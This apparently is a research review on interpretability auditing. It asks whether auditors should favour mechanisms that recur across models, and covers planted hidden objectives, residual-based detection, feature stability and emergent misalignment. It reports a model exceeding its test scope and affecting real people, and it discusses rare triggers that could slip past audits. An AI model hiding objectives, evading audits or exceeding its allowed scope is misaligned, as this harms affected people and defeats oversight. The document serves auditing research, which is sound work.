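Some researchers have noticed that searching for common structure conflicts with an interest in differences. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied four copies of a very small language model, with about 3 million weights, that differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data. They slightly disturbed the weights of each of the model's 16 attention heads to measure how strongly the prediction of each word piece depended on that head. They then mapped the word pieces, placing those with similar patterns of dependence close together.

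The four maps looked very similar, even though the heads responsible differed from copy to copy. All four included what Wang and colleagues call a "spacing fin", a group of blank spaces that follow other blank spaces, which suggests that the models learn to count them. In two of the copies this group separated from the rest of the map partway through training, but in the other two it did not. The researchers had examined only one copy closely and do not know why the others differed. In an appendix they acknowledge "some tension in desiring universality" while also wanting to detect meaningful differences between seeds.

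An auditor of the finished models would hardly care how the fin formed. But an auditor who examined the fin closely in one model, and only checked that it looked similar in the other three, could certify those three based on evidence from the first.

Developers increasingly need explanations of single cases. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, has moved over the past year towards research that could help with safety soon. This includes "forensic investigation" and "root-cause analysis" of particular incidents. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar practical turn a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Neither change of priorities implies a view on whether mechanisms recur.

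One of the incidents shows how specific an investigator's questions can be. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a security exercise. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the security safeguards of Anthropic's general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. An investigator has to explain why this model acted that way in those nine runs, so even its other 34 runs are an imperfect guide.

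Lindsey also gives a reason to expect that fewer flaws will be discovered the way the goblins were. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. As more of the reasoning happens inside the network, auditors can learn less from outputs. They then have to choose what to look for among a very large number of internal features, and a preference for familiar ones affects the result more.

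### A prior is not a veto

Defenders of a recurrence prior can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that a prior only sets the starting odds. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of an explanation after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more probable the observation is under that explanation than under its rival. An auditor who starts out thinking an idiosyncratic mechanism unlikely can therefore still be convinced of it by the evidence.

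A few dozen extra trials can be enough to overcome a strong mistaken prior, as a pair of four-unit networks constructed by He and colleagues shows. In one network the units feed back into each other, and in the other the signal passes along a chain, but both give the same outputs for the same inputs at the moment of response. If an auditor starts at even odds, recording a single internal unit produces odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. An auditor who has seen many chains might instead start at 1,000 to 1 against feedback. If evidence accumulates at the same rate, that auditor will reach even odds after about 39 trials and 20 to 1 in favour of feedback after about 56.

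An auditor who records only inputs and outputs will never overcome the prior, because for this pair of networks such trials provide no evidence either way. After a million of them, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 against the truth. So the reply succeeds only if the auditor makes observations that could prove the prior wrong. The same prior may discourage this, since few people with limited time will examine a network's internals for something they consider a thousand-to-one chance.

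To use Bayes' rule, an auditor also needs a list of candidate explanations. The auditor can reserve some probability for "a mechanism nobody has described", but that candidate makes no definite predictions, so no particular experiment will favour it. It becomes more probable only when the known mechanisms fail to account for something. If a familiar explanation accounts for most of the behaviour, as flattery did for the business plans, the auditor may never see that explanation fail.

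An auditor can keep a recurrence prior and limit the damage by using it only to choose which claim to test first, and leaving it out of the verdict. The method He and colleagues use to certify claims, for example, uses no prior. An auditor can also judge how much attention an explanation deserves separately from how likely it is. A 1% chance that a model is secretly loyal to a government may deserve more of the auditor's time than a 90% chance that it has picked up a harmless turn of phrase.

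Familiar mechanisms can even help an auditor find unfamiliar ones, if the search continues after the first match. Wang and colleagues found the spacing fin by first locating the well-known induction circuit in their map, then looking for other changes of similar size that the circuit did not explain. The map also had to be detailed enough, because the fin no longer stood out when they plotted only the three largest patterns of variation, which make up 98% of the total.

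## A third view: recurrence as a baseline to subtract

The third view is that auditors should catalogue the features that many networks share, subtract them from a new network, and focus on the rest. This generalises the way Wang and colleagues found the spacing fin. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare this kind of work with tools that let programmers review only the code that changed between two versions.

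Catalogues shared by several models already existed. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one dictionary with a separate encoder and decoder for each model, and *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) translates a new model's activity into concepts that already have labels. Wu and Che's reference feature atlas adds a second dictionary for what the shared one misses, which makes it the most developed version of the third view.

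### How the atlas works

The auditor starts with a reference panel, a set of *k* models that researchers have already studied, and runs the same text through all of them. At position *x* in the text, panel model *i* has internal activity *h*ᵢ(*x*). An encoder *E* takes the activity of all *k* models at once and produces a single list of feature strengths:

*z*(*x*) = *E*(*h*₁(*x*), …, *h*ₖ(*x*)).

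In Wu and Che's atlases this list has 65,536 entries, nearly all of them zero at any one position. Each panel model also has its own decoder *D*ᵢ, a matrix that converts *z* back into an approximation of that model's activity. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoders together to minimise the sum, over the panel, of

FVU = ‖*h*ᵢ − *D*ᵢ*z*‖² / ‖*h*ᵢ − *h̄*ᵢ‖²,

where *h̄*ᵢ is the model's average activity. FVU stands for "fraction of variance unexplained". It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that is no better than always guessing the average. Because the models share *z*, a feature about phishing has the same entry number for all of them, and researchers need to interpret it only once.

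When a new model arrives, the auditor freezes the encoder and runs neutral text through both the panel and the new model. The auditor then uses linear regression to fit only a decoder for the new model, *D*⋆, so that *D*⋆*z* is as close as possible to the new model's activity *h*⋆. In one test, this needed only 52,622 tokens (words or pieces of words). Because the encoder never receives the new model's activity, *D*⋆*z* is a prediction of that activity based entirely on the panel models' activity on the same text.

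The auditor then computes the residual,

*r*(*x*) = *h*⋆(*x*) − *D*⋆*z*(*x*),

and trains a second sparse dictionary on *r* alone.

Wu and Che call the two resulting sources of evidence the atlas channel and the residual channel. The atlas channel measures how strongly the new model uses each familiar feature by the length of that feature's column in *D*⋆. One feature responds to requests for phishing emails, secret tracking and false rumours. On a logarithmic scale where 0 is a model's median column, it scores 0.49 for Mistral, between 0.13 for Qwen and 0.74 for OLMo-2, so an auditor of Mistral would see nothing unusual. Familiar features also affect behaviour in models the atlas was not trained on. When Wu and Che strengthened ten features associated with refusal, Mistral's refusals of harmful requests rose from 28% to 58% and Qwen's from 74% to 98%, while neither model refused any of 100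 harmless requests.

The residual channel lists features for activity that the panel did not predict. These features have no descriptions, so the auditor has to interpret and test each one from scratch.

### Three planted objectives in two models

Wu and Che used five models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma-2 and OLMo-2. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, then treated the omitted model as the new one. They used LoRA to give each of these two models three hidden objectives, one at a time. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for the epicycles of Ptolemaic astronomy, and to advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody deity.

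They collected answers from each of the six altered models to prompts that bring out the objective and to harmless control prompts. They trained a residual dictionary of 4,096 features on these transcripts and ranked the features by how much more active they were when the objective was showing. On Mistral, they compared the result with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and with a crosscoder that paired the altered model with Llama.

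| Method | Average rank of the best feature related to the objective | Median activity ratio, objective to control, in the top six features | Training data for each new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas with residual channel | 1 | 8.5 | 52,622 tokens and 360 transcripts |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 12 | 9.7 | 400 million tokens |
| Crosscoder | 9 | 10.7 | 400 million tokens |

The residual channel ranked the planted objective first in every run, on both Qwen and Mistral. The other two methods also found it, usually among their first twenty features, though Wu and Che are right that neither recovered it as the top feature. Their top features separated objective from control transcripts at least as sharply as the atlas did.

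The comparison also changes both the training data and whether a baseline is subtracted. In the Mistral dessert run, 9,991 of the 17,056 tokens used to train the residual dictionary came from answers to prompts that bring out the objective. The other methods learned from 400 million tokens, of which such answers presumably made up only a small part. Wu and Che credit the subtraction, arguing that once the atlas accounts for common vocabulary and chat formatting, these no longer compete with the objective for places in the dictionary. That is plausible, but a dictionary trained mostly on dessert advertising will probably learn a dessert feature with or without the subtraction. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same few hundred transcripts would separate the two explanations, but the comparison does not include one.

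Steering gives better evidence that the residual features matter. Wu and Che combined the top six into one direction and steered against it at every step while the model wrote its answer. Averaged over the six models, the share of answers showing the objective fell from 100% to 58.8% at strength −14, to 5% at −15 and to zero at −16. Steering only while the model processed the prompt had no effect, even at strength −64.

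The control answers never showed the objective during steering, but they hadn't shown it before either, so this provides little evidence about side effects. Wu and Che acknowledge that steering can make answers generic, and an answer that is generic enough will not recommend a dessert. They present the steering as a diagnostic test, not a repair.

### A political pattern in Qwen

Wu and Che also applied the method to the original Qwen model, with nothing planted in it. When they replaced Qwen's activity with the atlas's prediction, its next-word predictions changed about seven times as much as they did when Qwen was on the panel. To see what the atlas was missing, they compared 96 political transcripts with 96 neutral ones. The atlas channel showed the same political topics for Qwen as for Mistral, including public order, civil liberties and elections. Qwen's residual channel also contained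 a group of features for particular ways of writing about those topics, such as justifying emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order above individual rights.

They then steered Qwen away from this group of features on two sets of prompts, collecting 1,000 answers for each. Before steering, Qwen always refused to engage with the first set, and afterwards it refused 64% of the time. On the second set, it had always favoured law and order over individual rights, and this fell to 42%. Its answers to 100 questions about mathematics, code, recipes and weather hardly changed. Jiralerspong and Bricken provide some support for the finding using a different method, a crosscoder, with which they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in a later model, Qwen3-8B.

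Wu and Che describe the result as evidence about Qwen relative to four Western-trained models and one set of prompts. They say that the same pattern might become part of the shared baseline if the panel included more closely related models. They found no political prompts on which Qwen was neutral to begin with, and an automated rubric scored the answers, with no human check. Political features in the residual are not unique to Qwen, though their content differs. Mistral's residual also had a political group, which included denying protest permits in the name of public order.

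### What the residual contains

The residual is large. On ordinary text, the atlas left unexplained 59% of the variance in Mistral's activity and 73% in Qwen's. It also left 31% to 53% unexplained in the panel models, which cannot be foreign to the atlas because it was built from them.

Wu and Che argue that Qwen's 73% reflects its absence from the panel rather than a poor fit, because the figure is only 53% when Qwen is included. But leaving Mistral out raised its figure even more, from 35% to 59%, and any model will probably fit worse when the encoder has no access to its activity. Qwen is no more unusual than Mistral by this measure, but it stands out on two others. Substituting the atlas's prediction disturbs Qwen's next-word predictions more than Mistral's, and Qwen's pattern of reliance on the familiar features is much less like its panel's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.34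 against 0.71 for Mistral. The size of the residual is also uncertain. In the tests with planted objectives, Wu and Che report that the decoder left only about 12% of the altered Mistral's activity unexplained on neutral text. That is hard to reconcile with 59%, although the two measurements used different samples.

A dictionary can also miss ordinary things. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a second dictionary on the errors of a first, as Wu and Che do, but within a single model and with no panel. The second dictionary captured chemistry, Russian and the language of United Nations debates. On Russian text, adding it raised the explained share of a Qwen model's activity from 45.5% to 72.5%. The first dictionary had learned from general educational web pages and had not covered those subjects well. *Feature Superposition in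 Neural Networks* (2026) adds that such errors can mix fitting mistakes with structure that a sparse dictionary represents poorly, however well it is trained.

This weakens Wu and Che's claim that residual features are outside the panel "by construction". The construction guarantees only that one atlas, with a linear decoder, did not predict them. A panel model might have the same feature, and the atlas might have failed to predict it there too. One check would be to compute residuals for the panel models as well, and to discount any feature that also appears in theirs.

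A feature that really is absent from the panel may still be harmless. Wu and Che say in an appendix that residual evidence is "not automatically unsafe" but deserves priority in review. That review could take a long time, because when they trained residual dictionaries on ordinary web text, Qwen's had 6,723 active features and Mistral's had 2,939. To choose among thousands of unlabelled features, an auditor needs some other criterion, such as a connection to behaviour that would matter if it were real.

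### Finding an objective before it shows

In the planted-objective tests, that criterion came from the transcripts. Wu and Che already had prompts that brought out the objective every time and control prompts that never did, and they ranked features by the difference. Anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed the dessert. The tests show that the method can locate the internal cause of a behaviour the auditor has already seen, but not that it can reveal an objective nobody suspects.

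The second task is harder because fine-tuning changes a model's activity much less on unrelated text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) measured this change in 80 fine-tuned models, each trained to conceal a secret word. They expressed it as a share of the normal variation between neutral prompts. Across the four original models, the median change was 9% to 18% on neutral prompts and 26% to 72% on prompts about the secret-word game. If an atlas leaves close to 59% of a model's activity unexplained, the trace of a hidden objective on neutral text would be a small part of that residual.

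Blasi Núñez and colleagues nevertheless recovered many of the secrets from neutral prompts alone. They subtracted the activity of the original model from that of its fine-tuned copy, and passed the difference to a network that describes activity in words. For most of the models, the descriptions included the secret word. This baseline shares nearly everything with the copy except the fine-tuning, so subtracting it leaves far less irrelevant activity. An outside auditor may not have the original model, and the subtraction would also remove any objective that the original model already has.

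Even these results may be too encouraging. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that models fine-tuned on one narrow subject carry unusually strong traces of that subject, even when processing unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, and broad chat training left few or none. A model trained only to promote a dessert is therefore likely to be easier to audit than one that picked up a preference for a supplier from thousands of varied customer chats. Wu and Che list their use of synthetic objectives among their own paper's limitations.

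### Flaws that the subtraction removes

Subtracting a baseline helps auditors notice rare mechanisms but makes common ones easier to overlook. Wu and Che state in their limitations that a mechanism shared by every panel model "will not appear" in the residual. Their formulas suggest that a mechanism found in only one panel model can also be missing from the residual. Each model has its own decoder, so the atlas can include a feature that only one panel model uses, and *D*⋆ can then use that feature to explain the new model. If OpenAI had built an atlas with GPT-5.1 on the panel, the goblins in GPT-5.4 might not have appeared in the residual.

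Some serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes flattery as pervasive in leading models and cites a test in which it appeared in 58.2% of medical and mathematical queries. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. An auditor who fills a panel with the most accurate models available may therefore choose models that fail in the same way.

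The flaw still appears in the audit, because the atlas channel lists the feature and shows how strongly the new model uses it. An auditor who reads only the residual will miss it, and even one who reads both channels has to recognise a flaw that appears normal in the atlas. Wu and Che suggest building a panel from models that have already passed a safety review. Unusually weak use of a safety feature could then indicate that the new model lacks a protection the others have. This approach depends on how good the earlier reviews were.

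Harmful objectives can also be made from concepts that every model has. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four models, three of which are on Wu and Che's list of five. Fine-tuning them on subtly harmful advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. A model can have such features before this fine-tuning. For example, the "toxic persona" feature in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) came from a dictionary trained on GPT-4o's base model, the version that existed before it was made into a chat assistant. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about refusal, and advises researchers to watch how existing features change as well as search for new ones.

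Whether such an objective leaves a residual depends on when its features become active. Suppose that at some position the new model represents a familiar feature *j* with strength *s*, while the panel's shared code gives it strength *z*ⱼ. The feature then contributes (*s* − *z*ⱼ)*d*ⱼ to the residual, where *d*ⱼ is its column in *D*⋆. If the model that secretly favours one supplier represents that supplier while processing a business plan that never mentions it, the panel models do not, so *z*ⱼ is zero and the whole contribution goes into the residual. Once the answer names the supplier, the panel models process the name too, so *z*ⱼ rises and the residual shrinks to whatever extra strength the supplier has in the new model.

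The method can therefore still detect familiar concepts, and Wu and Che's results partly support this. Epicycles and the Flying Spaghetti Monster both appear in ordinary web text, so the panel models had probably learned about them, yet the residual channel ranked both objectives first. But the models given these objectives brought up their subjects openly in every answer to the test prompts. A harder test would plant an objective that changes which supplier a model recommends without ever making it say anything unusual.

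## How much of a network fails to recur, and whether that part matters

If nearly everything important in a network also appears in other networks, an auditor who favours recurring mechanisms will miss very little. Researchers have measured how much of a network fails to recur and what that part does, mostly in small models. But they have usually judged importance by a model's average error on ordinary text, and a mechanism that matters to an auditor can have almost no effect on that average.

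### Retraining the network

McCoy, Min and Linzen showed in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020) that networks with similar scores on one test can differ widely on another. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the random seed. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test pairs. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) searched five copies of GPT-2 for "universal" neurons, which respond to the same text in every copy. Only 4.16% of neurons qualified in the small version and 1.23% in the medium one. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025)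 found that the share in GPT-2 small grows during training, from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and that over 80% of universal neurons stay universal.

These low percentages exaggerate how much the networks differ. Since neurons often mix features, two networks can have the same feature spread over different neurons. Attention heads are easier to compare. For any prompt, each head produces a table of how much each word attends to each earlier word, and the table has the same layout in every network.

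Bali and colleagues used these tables to compare copies of 26 small designs, with two to 12 layers and at most 124 million weights. They trained 50 copies of each design, except for the two 12-layer ones, which got five each. To score a head *h* in one copy, they took its table for a prompt and computed the cosine similarity with the table of every head in the same layer of another copy. They averaged each similarity over 100 prompts, kept the best match, and then averaged the best matches over all the other copies:

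*S*(*h*) = (1/(*N* − 1)) Σₙ maxⱼ *s̄*(*h*, *j*ₙ).

Here *N* is the number of copies, *j*ₙ is a head in copy *n*, and *s̄* is the similarity averaged over prompts. A head with an exact counterpart in every copy scores 1.

Stability dipped in the middle of the network. In one typical eight-layer design, it fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers widened as networks got deeper, and in the eight-layer and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly, so heads had not simply moved up or down a layer. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from five words to 50, and auditors usually care about much longer conversations.

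The score of 0.70 measures similarity, not the share of heads that recur, and it may overstate how well heads in the middle layers agree. Attention is never negative, and the first word of a prompt can attend only to itself, so even two unrelated heads have some similarity. Taking the best of eight candidates raises the score further.

However, that figure comes from networks trained with Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights. When Bali and colleagues switched to AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at every step (weight decay), heads became substantially more stable in the deeper designs, while the models' prediction error hardly changed. Developers commonly train large language models with AdamW, so the less stable, Adam-trained networks may be less relevant. The result also means an auditor can't infer a model's internal stability from its performance.

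The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads, so different heads can apparently add up to similar overall activity. Bali and colleagues measured the stream differently, by comparing how each network arranges the same 100 prompts relative to one another, so its scores are not directly comparable with those for heads. But the result fits Trott's finding that heads attending to the previous word develop on a regular schedule but in unpredictable places.

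### Whether the unstable parts do anything important

Bali and colleagues also switched off each head in turn and measured the change in perplexity, a standard measure of average prediction error. Within each layer, they correlated this change with the head's stability. The correlation tended to become more negative with depth, so in deeper layers the unstable heads mattered more than the stable ones. Bali and colleagues suggest that the components most critical to performance may be the hardest to replicate. That would count against a recurrence prior, but the evidence is weak. They describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and each is calculated from the eight to 16 heads in a single layer.

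Nandan and colleagues found the reverse for neurons. Switching off the universal neurons disrupted GPT-2's predictions far more than switching off the others, especially in the first layer. They report that removing all the non-universal neurons, roughly 95% of the total, made very little difference. That is hard to believe as stated, and they may have removed only a sample, since their description of the method also mentions "control" neurons. Even so, a defender of the recurrence prior can reasonably cite the large effect of the universal neurons, which are a small share of the network.

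The best evidence that differences between seeds can matter comes from *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, by Yang and Park (2026). They built an artificial world of 5,175 cities and trained a small language model on statements about them, such as the distance between two cities. The model never saw the cities' coordinates, so it had to learn its own map. Yang and Park repeated this with 278 seeds, and the final losses (average prediction errors) all fell within a 5% band.

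They then fine-tuned every copy on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed the two groups. Accuracy on these mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and 216 of the 278 copies failed to generalise by Yang and Park's standard. Neither of the obvious checks, pretraining loss and accuracy on the familiar kind of question, would have revealed this. Only two of the 27 copies with the lowest pretraining loss were among the 15 best at generalising, and copies that failed on mixed questions did as well on familiar ones as copies that succeeded.

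Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal maps by training two poor copies to imitate the internal activity of one of the best copies, both before and during fine-tuning. The poor copies' accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When they were instead trained to imitate the good copy's outputs, accuracy stayed at about 0.07, although the copies' predictions came to agree more closely. A similar transfer of internal activity worked between seeds of two Pythia models. In the smaller one, accuracy on two-step questions of a kind not covered in fine-tuning rose from 0.256 to 0.403, but only when the researchers transferred activity from deep layers.

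A difference caused by a single seed can be invisible in a model's loss and still determine how the model behaves after its next round of training. Every copy had some map of the cities, and the maps differed in quality, so this is not the kind of idiosyncratic mechanism auditors fear. Yang and Park also studied an ability rather than a hidden objective. But an auditor who examined one of the 278 copies and assumed the rest were equivalent would have been wrong about how many of them generalise.

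The fine-tuning seed mattered much less in Yang and Park's experiment, except for copies near the borderline, but it can matter more elsewhere. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the variance in accuracy across five fine-tuning seeds was 18.22 on one standard language test and 0.07 on another. The paper suggests that larger datasets may explain the steadier results. If so, a company that fine-tunes on a small dataset should expect more variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five fine-tunes of a small Llama model on the same data had harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82. All of the fine-tuned models in that comparison were more harmful than the models they started from, so the direction of the change recurred even though its size varied.

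### Retraining only the dictionary

Bali and colleagues' scores measure how much networks differ. Most other published figures on features come from retraining sparse autoencoders on one fixed network, so they show only how far an auditor can trust a list of features.

The share of features that recur when a dictionary is retrained depends heavily on the dictionary's size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, retrained dictionaries of three sizes on a Gemini model that turns text into numerical summaries. Their results extend earlier work by Paulo and Belrose.

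| Study | Network | Features in the dictionary | Share with a match under another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embedding model | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

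The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Paulo and Belrose used a stricter definition of a match, which required a feature to agree in both the direction that detects it and the direction that writes it back. But within each study, larger dictionaries overlapped less between runs. This affects auditors looking for something specific, who need a large dictionary because a small one has room only for broad topics.

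Peng and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose a network's activity really is built from a fixed set of features, and *p*ᵢ is the share of texts in which feature *i* is active. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a well-trained dictionary of size *m* contains every feature for which

*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* · *T*(*m*),

where *C* is a constant and *T*(*m*) is the sum of the shares of all features less common than the *m*-th. Common features pass this test easily. A rare feature passes only if the dictionary is so large that all the features beyond its capacity, added together, are rare too. The theorem guarantees that some features are present and does not rule out the others, and simulated dictionaries recovered many more than it promises.

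The experiments by Peng and colleagues fit the theory. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 persisted, meaning that they had a match in every one of five larger dictionaries. In dictionaries of 16,384 features or more, a feature that persisted was more frequent than one that did not in about 80% to 92% of comparisons. Barez and colleagues also say in their survey that frequent features with a clear meaning are usually stable across seeds, while rare or context-specific ones vary.

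Paulo and Belrose found a similar but less consistent pattern when they trained nine dictionaries on Pythia-160M. About 35% of features appeared in only one of the nine. The features that fired least often had no match in any other dictionary, but a significant number of unmatched features fired more often than features that all nine shared. Many unmatched features were also interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. A second dictionary had no similar feature, so an auditor who used only that dictionary would not have known that the network distinguishes such citations.

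### What the unstable features are

Gerasimov and colleagues used 96 GPT-2 dictionaries to estimate how likely each feature was to recur in another dictionary. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. Around half of the 16,384 features were stable, and 8% to 10% were unstable. With more training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

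Unstable features fired on 0.18% of words and word pieces on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling rather than meaning. One fired on "Tor" at the start of a word, while a typical stable feature fired on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. A language model wrote a short explanation of each feature, and the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones. GPT-5 sorted explanations into the two groups with 88% accuracy without being told what the groups were.

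Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how important features were by deleting them from the dictionary's reconstruction and feeding the result back into GPT-2. They deleted four unstable features for every stable one, to allow for the unstable features' lower activity. Deleting the unstable features still had much less effect on GPT-2's average loss, which suggests that an auditor who ignored them would miss little.

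However, a real feature can fail to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial data built from 100 known features. They spread 80 of these through a 32-dimensional space and confined the other 20 to a single plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 had only about a 25% chance of recurring. Each dictionary recovered the plane but represented it with a different set of directions. The same process could explain why GPT-2's unstable features share a region that recurs, though they say it need not account for every unstable feature.

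Part of the instability comes from the standard autoencoder design. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the step that guesses all the feature strengths at once with a search for the best strengths for each input. Across two vision models and two language models, their dictionaries agreed 17.6% better between seeds than the average of six existing designs, but only 1.9% better than the best of them. On artificial data, the existing designs did well with small dictionaries and evenly distributed features, but their accuracy fell sharply when dictionaries grew and some features became much rarer than others. The new method stayed close to perfect. It was less consistent on real networks, and the paper tested only relatively small ones.

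These experiments also suggest that a feature that keeps recurring is probably not an artifact of dictionary training. In Choi and colleagues' artificial tests, dictionaries that agreed more between seeds were also closer to the correct one, with a correlation of 0.90. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although automatic explanations of the features could still score well. Failure to recur is much weaker evidence that a feature is an artifact, because a rare feature can be real and still not recur.

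Dictionaries can also be unstable even when networks agree. *PhysSAE* (2026) describes an experiment that varied both the network seed and the dictionary seed, using small networks trained to solve equations from physics. Dictionaries trained on the same network matched poorly, with an average similarity of about 0.35, yet a measure of how causal effects are localised held steady across networks. The opposite is also possible. If one company's model has a strong and frequent behaviour that no other model shares, the corresponding feature might recur in every dictionary trained on that model. An auditor who keeps only features known from other networks would discard this feature, although selecting for recurrence across dictionaries would keep it.

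### Why average loss is a poor test for an auditor

A language model's loss on a word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. Average loss is a sensible measure of which parts of a network contribute most to its predictions overall, but an auditor may care more about one answer in a hundred thousand.

Suppose a feature fires on one word in 100,000 and shifts the loss there by 5 nats. That is a drastic change, since it multiplies or divides the probability of the next word by *e*⁵, or about 148. But the effect on average loss is only

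5 × 1/100,000 = 0.00005 nats.

A feature that fires on 0.44% of words, the average for Gerasimov and colleagues' stable features, would have the same effect on the average loss if it shifted the loss by about 0.011 nats each time it fired. That changes the probability of the next word by about 1%. Ranking features by their effect on average loss would therefore make a feature that overturns the model's behaviour in rare cases look as unimportant as one that barely changes it.

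Deleting many features together does not solve the problem. Deleting a thousand features like the rare one would shift average loss by 0.05 nats, which a careful test might detect. But a hidden objective may need only one feature, and the test would not distinguish that feature's effect from the effects of the others.

Small samples make detection harder still. Bali and colleagues used 100 prompts of 15 to 80 tokens (words or word pieces), or at most 8,000 tokens in total. A mechanism that responds to one token in 100,000 at random has a 92% chance of never activating in a sample of 8,000. Nandan and colleagues used 5 million tokens, enough for about 50 activations, but an average over the whole sample would still obscure them. A larger sample of ordinary text won't help if the trigger never occurs in such text.

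Suppose the company model that secretly favours one supplier does so only when a customer's reference number begins with certain letters. The feature for that trigger would fire rarely, respond to a fragment of text and have almost no effect on average loss, like Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable features. An auditor who discarded features for being rare, having a dull explanation or not recurring in a second dictionary could discard this one for any of those reasons. Requiring all three before discarding a feature would offer little extra protection, because the properties tend to occur together.

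This is only a resemblance, and nobody has shown that the triggers of hidden objectives usually end up among unstable features. Most features that seem to detect "Tor" at the start of a word probably do only that. But the studies that found unstable features unimportant averaged over all the text, so they could not have distinguished such a feature from one that detects a trigger.

A better test measures a feature's effect only where it fires. For the rare feature in the calculation, this gives 5 nats instead of 0.00005. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionary, 8% to 10% of features is about 1,300 to 1,600, few enough for an automated tool to test each one this way. The auditor would still need text that contains the trigger, and would also have to check the model's own answers, since a preference for one supplier may change what the model recommends without much affecting how well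 it predicts human-written text.

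## Whether mechanisms created by fine-tuning recur

The argument against a recurrence prior assumes that fine-tuning a model on unusual data creates a mechanism that no other model has. If different data instead produced bad behaviour through similar mechanisms, past cases would help an auditor find the next one. The best evidence on this comes from emergent misalignment, because researchers have produced it in many models and compared what changed inside them.

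Researchers discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on only insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then answered questions unrelated to programming by suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly and arguing for eradicating humanity. When the original researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. So the model seems to learn from what the code implies about its author, as well as from the code itself. Later studies have mostly fine-tuned models on bad advice about medicine, money or sport, which has a stronger effect.

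### One direction in several models

To find a misalignment direction, researchers typically average a model's internal activity over misaligned answers and subtract the average over aligned ones. They can then remove that direction from the activity *h* while the model writes, replacing *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*,

where *v* is the direction scaled to length 1. If misaligned answers become rarer, the direction contributed to them.

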